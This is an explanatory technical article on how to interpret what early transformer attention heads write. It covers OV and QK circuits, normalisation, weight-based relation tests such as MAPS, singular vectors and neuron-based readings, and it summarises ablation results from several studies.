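# Reading what early attention heads write: output-value weights, attention targets and tests by activation and ablation

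## What an attention head writes, and why the first layers are a special case

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position in the sequence, it computes a score for every token that could come next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts at most 1,024 at once. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, give the example of "Libertarian", which such a model receives as two tokens, "Liber" and "tarian".

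The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 has a second table with one vector for each position in the text, and it adds the position's vector to the token's embedding. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position from the first layer to the last.

Layers then add to the stream in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. GPT-2 small has twelve such pairs. The attention layer is the only part of the model that carries information between positions. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. The stream after any layer therefore equals the embedding plus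 the output of every attention and MLP layer so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this sum as central to this kind of analysis because it breaks the computation into separate contributions.

Researchers call multiplying the stream vector by a matrix "reading" and adding a vector to the stream "writing". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

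### The head equation

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Layers and heads are usually numbered from zero, so L0H1 is head 1 of layer 0, the first layer. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's computation in three steps. Let x_j be the stream vector at position j.

1. At every position the head computes a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j.
2. At position i it mixes the value vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. The number A_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j.
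3. It turns the mixture back into a stream-sized vector, W_O r_i, and adds that to the stream at position i.

Nothing nonlinear stands between these steps, so they collapse into one line:

write_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The matrix W_V reads from the attended position and W_O writes to the current one. The attention weights depend on two other matrices, the query and key weights W_Q and W_K, whose product is W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The head scores each pair of positions as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, divided by the square root of the head dimension. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores for position i and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights are positive and sum to one. In a GPT-type model, position i can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

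If a head at the third position gives weight 0.75 to the first position, 0.25 to the second and almost nothing to itself, its write is very nearly 0.75 W_OV x_1 + 0.25 W_OV x_2. If the token at the second position changes and the weights stay the same, the write changes by exactly a quarter of W_OV times the change in x_2. In this sense, the write is linear in its inputs when the attention pattern is fixed. In an ordinary run, the new token would also change the scores and therefore the weights. To separate the two effects, Elhage and colleagues propose running the model twice, once to record every attention pattern and again with those patterns fixed. They divide the head into a QK circuit, which selects the source, and an OV circuit, which determines what a given source contributes.

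The separation is exact, which limits what one head can do. In small one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", where the right continuations are "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head writes the same direction for "keep" in both places, so if it raises the scores of these two phrases, it must also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors.

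The sum over heads is exact too. Standard descriptions of attention join the mixtures r_i from all the heads end to end and multiply the result by one large output matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's mixture by its own block of that matrix and adding up the writes. Heads are units of the architecture, but a single function can span several of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-layer model in which attention to recent tokens spans several heads of the same layer.

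In GPT-2 small, each head has dimension 64, so W_V is a 64-by-768 matrix and W_O is 768 by 64. Their product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because W_V reduces every input to 64 numbers. The head therefore maps at least 704 independent directions in the stream to zero and cannot carry information that lies along them. Every vector it can add to the stream lies in the 64-dimensional space spanned by the columns of W_O, whatever the text and wherever the head attends. Bushnaq and colleagues draw the same conclusion for their model, where each head reads from and writes to a small subspace, and they compare those subspaces between heads.

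The individual entries of W_V and W_O are much less meaningful than the product, W_OV. Multiplying W_V on the left by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and W_O on the right by its inverse changes both matrices but leaves W_OV the same. The coordinates of the value vector are therefore arbitrary, so work on what heads write starts from W_OV.

### Biases and normalisation

The head equation leaves out two complications found in real models. One is a fixed bias vector b_V that many models add to each value vector. It contributes Σ_j A_ij W_O b_V to the write, which equals W_O b_V because the attention weights sum to one. This is harmless, since the added vector is the same at every position and for every text. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a software library for analysing language models, uses this fact to move the value biases of all heads into a single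 output bias for the layer. The move does not affect what the model computes, but it changes what counts as the head's own output, which matters when a researcher sets that output to zero.

Normalisation is less tidy. Before a head reads the stream, most models rescale it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts from the vector x the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ(x), multiplies each entry by a learned weight γ and adds a learned bias β. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and so is multiplying by γ. Both can go into the value matrix in advance, by replacing W_V with

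W_V diag(γ) (I − 11ᵀ/d)

where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and d is the width of the stream. The bias β goes into the constant. Only the division is left over, because σ depends on the vector that the head is reading. With the folded matrix in place of the original, the head equation becomes

write_i = Σ_j (A_ij / σ_j) W_OV x_j + constant

Dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so the leftover scale cannot change the direction of any single source's contribution, though it can change the proportions in which several sources mix. RMSNorm, a variant common in newer models, doesn't subtract the mean but leaves the same scale.

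How much this matters depends on where the scale enters. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the usual shortcut of treating the scale as a constant. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they estimated the direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the final normalisation scale frozen, and compared it with the true direct effect. The estimates were off by 49% of the average size of the effect. They also fine-tuned versions of every GPT-2 model in which a fixed number replaces σ throughout. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error, rose by about 0.03 in the largest of these, and in the small one the gap between estimate and true effect fell to zero. The 49% error concerns a head's effect on the model's output and not the directions in W_OV, but it is a reason not to infer the size of that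 effect from the head's write alone.

Kamoda and colleagues show that the normalisation scale also affects attention at the very start of GPT-2. The embedding of the first position has an unusually large variance. Without normalisation, the attention score for that position is negative. Normalisation divides this score by a large number, which brings it close to zero and often above the scores of other positions. The first token of the text therefore receives extra attention, whatever that token is.

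### Layer 0 and the layers after it

A head in layer 0 reads the residual stream before any layer has written to it. In GPT-2, the vector at position j is then e_t + p_j, the embedding of the token t at that position plus the embedding of the position, with no information from neighbouring tokens. There are 50,257 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, which makes about 51 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to enumerate. Because W_OV (e_t + p_j) splits into W_OV e_t and W_OV p_j, the contribution of every possible source can be computed from about 51,000 matrix products and one scale σ for each token-position pair.

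The head's write is a weighted average of the vectors on the list, because the attention weights are positive and sum to one. Infinitely many averages are possible, but they all lie within the region the vectors enclose.

In some models, the only inputs to layer 0 are the token embeddings. Elhage and colleagues worked with models that add position information only where the head computes queries and keys, so it never enters the stream. Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which have the same property. As Bushnaq and colleagues write it, a rotation that depends on the distance between two positions sits between W_Qᵀ and W_K, and W_OV contains no such term. One can therefore normalise each token embedding once, in advance, and the problem of the leftover scale disappears for that layer. A token's position still affects how much attention it gets, but not what it contributes when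 attended to.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines the first-layer head of a small model. For each source, the head writes almost exactly the sum of a constant, a vector that depends on the token and a vector that depends on the position. Normalisation could have introduced an interaction between token and position, but this interaction accounts for less than 0.002% of the variance. The head also spreads its attention almost evenly over all positions so far, so its output at any point is close to a constant plus two running averages, one of the token vectors and one of the position vectors.

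To see how each source token affects the score of each possible next token, Elhage and colleagues multiplied W_OV by the embedding table on one side and by the table that produces the output scores on the other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the result has some 2.5 billion entries per head. They compare the understanding this gives to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, who can follow every step of the computation but can't hold all of it in mind.

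From layer 1 on, a head's possible inputs are too many to list. The stream at the tenth token of a text now contains whatever layer 0 wrote there, which may depend on all ten tokens, and there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences. Algebra can still handle part of the problem. If a head h in layer 0 writes something that a head h′ in layer 1 then moves, the combined effect goes through the product of their two matrices, W_OV of h′ times W_OV of h. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) derives this product and the corresponding ones for queries and keys by leaving out normalisation and the MLP layers. Both omissions matter, because the nonlinear function inside an MLP layer has no equivalent matrix and σ now depends on everything that earlier components have written.

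The limit on rank holds at every depth, so even a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small can write in only 64 dimensions. But the deeper a head is, the less we can say about its inputs without running the model. A head in layer 1 reads a stream in which the outputs of twelve heads and one MLP have been added to the embeddings, and by layer 11 that has grown to 132 heads and eleven MLPs.

### Features, directions and the tools for finding them

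A list of vectors is hard to interpret until someone connects the vectors with properties of text. Researchers do this by looking for features rather than interpreting single coordinates. The coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this word is plural" or "this line is nearly full". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, a vector whose length does not matter, and that the dot product of the stream with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as features that occupy curved or multi-dimensional shapes.

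Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. It has not been established for large language models, and single neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons. If the hypothesis is right, a head that writes along one feature's direction also writes a little along many others. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.04, positive or negative, so a small overlap between what a head writes and a feature's direction is not evidence that the two are related.

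Two common ways to find directions are probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a known property from recorded activations (the vectors that a model computes while it runs), and its weight vector gives a direction for that property. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. An SAE doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training objective penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. People then have to work out what each direction stands for.

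Ablation tests whether the model uses a component's output. The researcher replaces that output with zero, with an average or with its value on another input, and measures what changes in the rest of the model.

These tools answer different questions about a head, and the answers can disagree. W_OV shows what the head can write without running any text, and in layer 0 it shows this for every possible source. What the head writes on real text also depends on where it attends, which has to be measured from recorded activations. W_OV may map a token to a striking direction even though the head rarely attends to that token. Conversely, Elhage and colleagues note that heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so a high attention weight can accompany almost no write. Only an intervention such as ablation can show whether the model's output depends on what the head writes,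 because the vector may have no effect on any later layer or may repeat what another head has already supplied.

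## Reading a head's write directions from its weights

A head's write is always a combination of the columns of W_O, so one might hope to interpret those columns one at a time. That fails because many different sets of columns describe the same head. Take a head of dimension two, with columns a and b in W_O and rows p and q in W_V. When it attends to a vector x, it writes

a (p·x) + b (q·x)

For every x this equals (a + b)(p·x) + b ((q − p)·x), so a head with columns a + b and b behaves identically. More generally, we can replace W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, without changing the head's output. A suitable M turns the first column of W_O into any non-zero vector in the span of its columns. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that a model's position encoding doesn't matter here, since the change acts only after the attention weights are computed.

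Engineers already use this freedom. *FPTQuant* (2025) describes how to merge such an M into the value and output weights before rounding a model's numbers to fewer bits. Apart from rounding, the converted model computes the same function, but the columns of W_O change, so a researcher who had labelled them would have to label them again.

W_OV doesn't have this ambiguity. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that if the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same W_QK, two sets of weights that compute the same attention function must have the same W_OV for every head, up to the order of the heads. The condition on W_QK matters because two heads with identical attention weights affect the stream only through the sum of their W_OV matrices, so one could shift part of one matrix into the other without changing the model. Real heads rarely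 match exactly, but when several heads in layer 0 attend almost alike, it is safer to interpret the sum of their W_OV matrices than any one of them.

W_O alone still limits the head's output to the space spanned by its columns, so the head cannot write a feature whose direction is orthogonal to that space. Overlap with the space is only weak evidence that the head writes the feature. A random direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream has on average a twelfth of its squared length inside any given 64-dimensional space, so chance alone would produce a cosine of about 0.29. Even a perfect overlap does not show that any input makes the head write in that direction.

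Bushnaq and colleagues compared the spaces that different heads read from and write to in their four-layer model, weighting directions by how much they matter on real data. They found that heads seemed to write to slightly more similar spaces than they read from, but called the effect very weak.

### Shared value heads and normalisation after attention

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights, but each head keeps its own W_Q and its own block of W_O. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B, four heads share each W_V. We can then choose only one change-of-coordinates matrix M per group, because changing the shared W_V requires the same compensating change in all four output blocks.

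All the heads in a group therefore read the same subspace of the stream and differ only in where they attend and what they write. A single column of W_O is still arbitrary, but the fifth columns of the W_O blocks for two heads in the group multiply the same coordinate of the value vector, so comparing them makes sense. If the two blocks are nearly proportional, the heads write nearly the same direction for any given source.

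Some models, including Google's Gemma 2, normalise the output of the attention layer before adding it to the stream. If y is the sum of all the heads' writes at a position, the stream receives diag(γ) y / σ(y), with γ and σ in the same roles as in normalisation before attention. One can fold in γ by replacing W_O with diag(γ) W_O, which changes the directions in the same way for every text. The scale is harder to handle because it depends on every head in the layer, so a large write by one head shrinks the contributions of the others even when all the attention weights stay fixed. The weights of such a model therefore determine the direction of a head's write for a given source but not its size. A few large entries in γ can also make unrelated heads appear to share a function, because γ stretches all their directions along the same coordinates.

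### Choosing what goes on each side

Most weight-based readings of a head have the form

S = Dᵀ W_OV E

Let the columns of E be input directions and the columns of D be output directions. The entry of Dᵀ W_OV E in row a and column b is d_aᵀ W_OV e_b, the dot product of d_a with what the head writes when it attends fully to e_b. Computing these entries doesn't require building the full 768-by-768 matrix W_OV, because Dᵀ W_O and W_V E need only 64 numbers for each direction.

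The choice of D and E determines what a reading can find. E should hold directions in which earlier components write, since the head's input is made up of the vectors they have written. D should hold directions with which later components read, since the head's output matters through the dot products they take with it. For a token, E holds its embedding and D holds its row of the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model uses to compute the token's output score. For an MLP neuron, E holds its output weights and D holds its input weights.

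A token's embedding and unembedding directions are easy to confuse, and in some models they differ a lot. GPT-2 uses the same table for both, but in models with separate tables the two directions need not agree. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating W_U as the inverse of the embedding matrix W_E. The product W_U W_E tends to capture which tokens follow which, so the embedding of "Barack" may give "Obama" a high score.

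### Tokens on both sides

If the input directions are token embeddings and the output directions are unembedding vectors, the recipe gives the token-to-token table W_U W_OV W_E. It has a column for each source token and a row for each token whose score the head can change. In Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, the most common pattern in these tables was copying, where attending to a token raises that token's own score and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar tokens. Some heads could also copy a word that is one token after a space but two tokens without it. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but "Ralph" without the space is split into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and raises the score of "alph".

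Each table has billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to summarize copying in a single number. An eigenvector of the table is a weighted set of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means the set raises its own scores. One set might contain plural words with positive weights and singular words with negative weights, so that each plural word raises the scores of plurals and lowers those of singulars. The calculation takes little compute because, for a head of dimension 64, the table has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, and they equal those of the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O.

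A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Judged by how far their eigenvalues skewed positive, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree. This agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables by hand.

A head can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores. Suppose there are only two tokens. Attending to the first adds 4 to its own score and 2 to the second's. Attending to the second subtracts 3 from the first's score and 1 from its own. The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, yet the second token lowers its own score. This can happen because the eigenvectors of such a table need not be at right angles. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so a head with only positive eigenvalues copies on average over tokens. Elhage and colleagues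 also examined the diagonal directly and counted how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's. The measures gave similar results, but none seemed to be a fully robust definition of copying.

The eigenvalues of W_OV can also be computed without involving any tokens, which could make them useful for early heads, whose output may have no simple description in terms of words. They show whether the head reads a direction from the stream and writes back along the same direction. Elhage and colleagues saw some heads that attend mostly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues, and suggest that these heads may erase information from the stream.

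The token-to-token table describes only the path from the embeddings through one head straight to the output scores. In a one-layer model without MLPs, that is all the head does. In a deeper model such as GPT-2 small, the table's input side fits layer 0, where the heads read embeddings, but eleven more attention layers and twelve MLP layers then process what those heads write. The output side fits the last layer better, though heads there read vectors that may differ greatly from the embeddings.

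### MAPS and the test of twenty relations

How well the table works in full-sized models is something Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, measured across every head of six models: Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 xl. Their method, MAPS, starts from a relation such as "country to capital", written as a list of pairs of single tokens like (France, Paris). For each pair (s, t), they look at the column of the table for the source s and check whether t is among the k highest scores. The relation score is

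φ = (number of pairs with t in the top k for s) / (number of pairs)

For most relations k is 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. For copying it is 1 or 3. If scores were random, a given target among 50,000 tokens would land in the top 10 about once in 5,000 tries. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if φ reaches 15%, a threshold they set after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. To find heads that suppress a target, they apply the same test to the lowest scores. Their 20 relations cover knowledge, grammar, translation and simple algorithms such as giving the first letter of a word.

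They first compared these scores with what heads write on real input. They gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England", multiplied each head's output at the last position by W_U and computed the same top-k fraction. They then correlated the two scores across heads. They repeated the test with each head at the last position attending only to that position. With this restriction, the correlation in Llama-3.1 8B was at least 0.71 for 16 of the 19 relations they list. It was highest for name copying, at 0.95, and lowest for matching a work to its location, at 0.44. With normal attention, these two correlations were almost the same, at 0.95 and 0.45, but the correlation for "word to last letter" fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

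These correlations are good evidence about the input side of the table. They show that, for most of these relations, the stream at a word's position still resembles the word's embedding closely enough for W_OV to produce similar outputs from both. The result also holds for names that the model splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or within 0.05 of it, and in the other 11 it was at least 0.63. The correlations are much weaker evidence about the output side, because both scores use W_U. The two scores could agree perfectly even if a head's output mattered only to later MLP layers and had nothing to do with the next token.

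The second check tests what the model uses. Elhelo and Geva gave the models tasks that need a particular relation, such as completing "The capital of France is", and zeroed the outputs of the heads that scored highest for that relation. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads. They also measured how removing the relation heads affected tasks that need other relations. The accuracies below, in percent, are for Pythia 12B.

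| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89, 90 |
| Year to following year | 92 | 0 | 87 | 83, 79 |
| Country to language | 100 | 8 | 96 | 89, 89 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92, 63 |
| Name copying | 100 | 24 | 100 | 90, 92 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91, 74 |
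| Object to superclass | 78 | 39 | 68 | 90, 87 |
| Noun to pronoun | 88 | 46 | 86 | 90, 88 |
| Copying | 100 | 68 | 100 | 95, 88 |
| Verb to past tense | 22 | 4 | 26 | 3, 2 |

For most relations, removing the heads greatly reduced accuracy on that relation and had less effect on other tasks. The main exception was "adjective to comparative", where it also reduced accuracy on other tasks by about a third. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded the drops in both comparisons. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time from Pythia 12B, about a tenth of the total, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for the ranking as a whole than for the label on any one head.

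MAPS also recovered heads that earlier circuit studies had identified in GPT-2 small and medium, and found others with similar scores, 25 in the small model and 46 in the medium. In the Llama models, heads that share value weights often implement the same relation or its suppressive variant, as one would expect since they read the same subspace.

### Why early heads resist the vocabulary

A fixed list of relations can only reveal functions that are on the list, so Elhelo and Geva also started from individual heads and looked for what each one does. They ranked source tokens by how much the head amplifies them, using the ratio ‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖, and kept the top 30. Dividing by embedding length stops tokens with long embeddings from dominating the list. For each of the 30, they took the five highest-scoring output tokens. They then gave the result to GPT-4o and asked it to describe a pattern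 or report that there was none. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o agreed with human judgement about whether a pattern existed.

In a test of this method on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share per layer was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Most of the heads classified by relation scores were also in the middle and upper layers.

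Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers may not yet work in the space of output words and may instead compute general-purpose features for later layers to use. This is especially plausible for layer 0. The input side of the table is close to exact there, so a failure to find patterns probably comes from the output side or from functions that pairs of tokens cannot express, such as the positional features Elhelo and Geva mention. The low rate in the last layers needs a different explanation, since the output of those heads goes through only a little more processing before it is mapped to the vocabulary. The problem there is more likely on the input side, because embeddings may be a poor approximation of what those heads read.

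An unreadable token table is therefore little evidence about what an early head does. The researcher may see no pattern simply because they compared the head's output with the wrong directions.

### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids choosing directions in advance. It writes W_OV as a sum of simple maps,

W_OV = Σ_k s_k u_k v_kᵀ

with at most 64 terms for a head in GPT-2 small. In each term the head measures how much of the input lies along v_k, multiplies by the strength s_k and writes the result along u_k. The v_k are all at right angles to one another, and so are the u_k. Unlike the columns of W_O, these directions depend only on W_OV. If no two strengths are equal, they are unique up to a simultaneous change of sign in u_k and v_k.

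The singular vectors are well defined but not necessarily meaningful. Features need not be at right angles, and a head that handles two features with overlapping directions will have singular vectors that mix them. When two strengths are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the corresponding vectors into quite different ones. Folding the normalisation weights γ into W_OV also changes the vectors, so researchers who handle normalisation differently may get different lists. The strengths also don't reflect how often each input direction occurs in text, so a head can have a very large s_k for a direction that hardly ever occurs.

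Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested how many of these directions a model needs for a task. They decomposed the value-output matrix of every head in GPT-2 small, with the biases included as an extra row, along with the query-key and MLP matrices. For each task, they then learned a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every singular direction. Training kept the masked model's predictions close to the original model's while penalising the sum of the mask values. Where the mask removed part of a direction's input, they replaced it with activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer.

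One task was indirect object identification, where the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With about 9% of the directions, the masked model reached an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. With 3% of the directions, it reached 0.75 on choosing a gendered pronoun, compared with 0.77. The third task was to predict a number greater than the one given in the prompt. With 5% of the directions, the masked model exactly matched the full model's output only a third of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Ahmad and colleagues' description of the loss as minimal.

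The directions selected by the masks reproduced the model's behaviour much better than the same number of the strongest directions. Reading only the first few singular vectors can therefore miss directions that matter to the behaviour. In L9H6, a head that earlier work had identified as copying names, the seventh direction separates names from verbs such as "went" and "gave", and the 28th responds to names wherever they appear. The first direction responds about 20 times more strongly to the opening token of the text than to later tokens, and similar directions appear in other heads whatever the task.

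Ahmad and colleagues also intervened on fixed directions in the space of output scores that favour "he" or "she". Changing the scalar activation along such a direction flipped the model's pronoun every time. This shows that those directions can control the output, but not that each singular vector is a unit of computation, which they acknowledge assuming without a formal justification. They tested only three tasks on one small model, and L9H6 is in the tenth of its twelve layers. For an early head, SVD can suggest a short list of directions, but researchers still need to compare each one with something whose meaning is known.

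### Directions that later layers read

One way to keep using the vocabulary to read early heads is to account for how later layers change a write before it reaches the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens, which can serve this purpose. As Elie describes the method in *J-space, open models*, one nudges the stream at layer ℓ, records how the stream at the final layer moves, and averages the response over many positions and prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. Replacing W_U with W_U J_ℓ gives each token a direction suited to layer ℓ, and the table for a head becomes W_U J_ℓ W_OV W_E. The reading then no longer comes from weights alone, and the average can hide effects that push in opposite directions in different texts.

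It is unclear how much early heads need such a correction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the J-lens to study what MLP neurons write, and moved some neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether they had the same effect there. It found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that held for heads in the first few layers as well, it would count against Elhelo and Geva's explanation. But the first few layers may be exceptions, and the finding may not apply to heads, because a neuron always writes along one fixed vector, while a head in GPT-2 small can write anywhere in a 64-dimensional space.

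A researcher looking for a specific property can use a probe's weight vector w as the output direction. The product wᵀ W_OV W_E then has one entry per vocabulary token, which shows how far attending to that token moves the probe's estimate. The character-counting work described in a later section uses this kind of reading. With a sparse autoencoder, the appropriate output directions are the encoder's, since the encoder detects the features. The usual limits of probes still apply, and an autoencoder may leave out or split the feature that matters.

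Other heads also read what an early head writes. For a head h in layer 0 and a later head h′, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* gives the product W_QK of h′ times W_OV of h when h changes the keys of h′, and replaces W_QK with its transpose when h changes the queries. This product can show that a head with an unreadable token table serves to steer another head's attention.

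### MLP neurons as output directions

The neurons in the MLP layer straight after a layer-0 head read its output most directly, with no other layer in between. In GPT-2 small, each of that layer's 3,072 neurons takes the dot product of the normalised stream with its own input weights, then applies a nonlinear function. With these weights as the rows of a matrix W_in, the table W_in W_OV W_E has about 154 million entries per head, a sixteenth as many as the token-to-token table.

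Another advantage of neurons over the columns of W_O is that their coordinates are not arbitrary. A rotation of the value vector cancels because there is no nonlinearity between W_V and W_O. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden units. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons before it would change the result. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis.

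A privileged basis may still be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Much of the field then turned to sparse autoencoders. Several studies from 2026 have reconsidered whether neurons are a natural unit.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" above "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two scores, kept the top ones and set the others to their average values. About 200 neurons preserved the difference almost completely, which is about as many as the autoencoder features needed for the same result. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse,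 partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output in the stream, which are not privileged. With a standard ranking method, circuits in those coordinates had to be about 100 times as large. The main tests cover four sentence templates, so they show that neurons can be an efficient basis, but not that most neurons have a clear meaning.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) made that broader claim. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the estimate depends on how many weak activations are counted and what is considered a single job. Shone and Dunlap's results on what neurons write are consistent with this. In the cases they sampled,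 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper also from Goodfire, gives firmer numbers for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's expert neurons, which belong to blocks that it switches on only for some tokens, raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that far outweighed the rest.

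inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models and found that the picture changes with size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons have clear jobs, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. It does mean that a reading of a head in terms of neurons can be accurate entry by entry and still be far too long for anyone to take in.

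A score in W_in W_OV W_E shows how far the head pushes a neuron's input, but that push may not change the neuron's output if the neuron stays in a range where its output is close to zero. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence through their strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, so a small push should matter mainly when other inputs have already brought the neuron close to those extremes. In Llama and Qwen models, each neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies one dot product by a nonlinear function of the other. A head therefore has two scores for every neuron, and whether a positive score raises or lowers the neuron's activation depends on what the rest of the residual stream contributes to the other factor.

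## How the token attended to changes the write

For each possible source position j, W_OV determines one output vector, o_j = W_OV x_j, with the normalisation scale included. The head's write at position i is the attention-weighted average of these vectors, write_i = Σ_j A_ij o_j, so it always lies within their convex hull.

If a head's W_OV has rank two, everything it writes lies in a plane. We can describe each output by its coordinates along two orthogonal unit vectors in that plane, u₁ and u₂. For example, the output might be (4, 0) for token a, (0, 2) for token b and (−2, 0) for token c.

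| Attention on a, b, c | Write | Length of write |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| 1/3, 0, 2/3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Moving all the attention from a to b turns the write by 90 degrees. Splitting it evenly between them puts the write at the midpoint of their outputs. In the last row, the outputs for a and c cancel. No attention pattern can make this head write (4, 2), the sum of the outputs for a and b, because that vector lies outside the triangle whose corners are the three outputs, even though it is in the plane spanned by the columns of W_O.

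Dropping the second coordinate leaves a head of rank one. Its matrix has the form u vᵀ, so its write is u multiplied by the number Σ_j A_ij (v·x_j). The outputs for the three tokens become 4u, 0 and −2u. The head always writes along the same line, and the attention target sets only the sign and size. An even split between a and b gives 2u, and so does two thirds on a and one third on c, so a later layer receives the same write from this head in both cases.

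A head in GPT-2 small can have rank 64, so the token attended to can change the write's direction in many more ways. But once a text has more than 65 tokens, there are always different attention patterns that produce exactly the same write.

Because the write is a weighted average of the o_j, its dot product with any output direction d lies between the smallest and largest values of d·o_j over the sources. In layer 0, one can compute these two values over every possible source, and the head's write along d stays between them for any text.

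Spreading attention usually shortens the write. If a head attends evenly to 64 tokens whose outputs have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, the write is an eighth as long as each output. Averaging doesn't shrink any component that all the outputs share. A head with diffuse attention is therefore better suited to writing what many tokens share than what distinguishes one of them.

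### Competition for attention

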